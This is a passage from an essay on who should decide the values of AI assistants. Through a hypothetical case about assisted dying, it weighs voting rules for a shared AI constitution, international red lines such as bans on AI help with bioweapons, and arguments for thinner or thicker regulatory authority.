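| The AI should explain assisted dying to adults who ask | 90% agree | 30% agree | 72% agree | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 |

Under majority rule, both statements pass and Birch has to answer Ben. If a statement needs a score of 0.5, only honesty passes, and the providers decide for themselves about assisted dying. If Cedar proposed a ban and it got the same votes, it would also pass under majority rule and fail the 0.5 requirement. So whoever chooses the counting rule decides how many values the constitution settles.

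I would use the score for rules that bind every provider, because it filters out contested questions almost automatically. But it also gives any large enough minority a veto. If the group of 300 were employers who liked their hiring software as it was, they could block a rule that protected applicants.

Even the model from the experiment might not satisfy Ben, because someone who asks what the law allows needs the facts, and a positive reframing may leave them out.

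### A few prohibitions that rival governments share

Some dangers cross borders, and a provider can avoid one country's law by moving to another. Governments could therefore agree on a few things that no AI system may do anywhere, such as helping to build biological weapons. If every government already opposes the conduct, such a ban requires almost no choice among competing values.

The United States and China have made a small start. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S.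 AI Dialogue". The channel and dialogue could lead to prohibitions, but they do not forbid anything themselves.

Outside government, Chinese and Western academics agreed on proposed red lines for AI in March 2024. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Hadfield and Clark think the two countries are unlikely to agree on shared AI standards. They cite an effort to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. A few prohibitions should be easier to agree on than detailed standards, because the governments don't need to share an idea of what a good AI system is like.

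Cheating would be harder to prevent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Governments can see a large data centre from space, but they can't tell what the models inside it are doing, so each would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most valuable technology or trust its rival.

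No treaty of this kind would mention Ben's question, because countries that allow assisted dying would never agree about it with countries that forbid it. His own legislature would decide, or his provider would if the legislature had made no rule.

### The case for a thicker authority

Ben's case is easy for people who want a thin authority, because he is an informed adult asking about his own life. People who want an authority to do more can point to harder cases.

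Suppose a 14-year-old asks the same question. Her use of Alder's assistant is not meaningful consent, and her parents may have no idea what she talks to it about. The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT suggest how much could be at stake. A common rule could require every assistant to treat her differently from Ben, but providers would then have to find out users' ages, which would somewhat reduce adults' privacy.

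Equality is another reason for a thicker authority. People with money and education will find it easier to choose a good assistant, and job applicants can't choose the software that rejects them. The floor against injuries would not protect these applicants. A thicker authority could require hiring software to treat groups fairly, as Colorado's original law did, though this would impose one idea of fairness on employers who hold another.

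A democracy also needs some shared facts. Mayer concedes that his communities might harden into "value-silos". If Birch's assistant told its users that assisted dying is illegal where it is legal, they and Alder's users would argue about reform without agreeing on what the current law is. A rule that assistants must describe the law correctly, if they describe it at all, would fix this and still let Birch decline. But whether legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people is also a factual question, and an authority that ruled on it would decide much of the dispute between Alder and Cedar. The FTC's proposal on accuracy has the same problem.

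Libertarians reply, as Kukathas warned, that each new power makes an authority more attractive to capture. Cedar, for example, would have more to gain from capturing an office that could already decide what children may hear and which claims are true.

They can also point out that authorities make mistakes, and that a common rule spreads those mistakes to everyone. Section 28, a British law of 1988, banned local councils from promoting homosexuality, and its supporters said it protected children. Parliament did not repeal it for England and Wales until 2003. David Cameron, who had defended it, apologised for it in 2009.

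The strength of the argument from error depends on whether people can notice a mistake and leave. Suppose an authority picks the right rule 80% of the time, while each of five providers of equal size picks it 60% of the time, independently of the others. With the authority, there is a 20% chance that everyone lives under a bad rule. With the providers, only 60% of users start with a good rule on average, but the chance that all five providers are wrong is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so there is nearly always a good one to move to. On average, users who can recognise it and switch will do better than under the authority, and users who can't will do worse.

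This makes the libertarian reply strong for Ben but weak for the child and the job applicant. The reply is also weaker if providers tend to make the same mistakes, which may happen if they train their systems in similar ways. I would therefore accept more extensive common rules for people who cannot leave, and keep the rules minimal for adults choosing for themselves.

Somebody would still have to decide who belongs in which group. Oregon's law on assisted dying covers only adults, but since 2014 Belgium has allowed euthanasia for terminally ill children of any age who understand the decision. If Ben were 17, a rule meant only to protect children could let Alder answer him in Belgium but not in Oregon.
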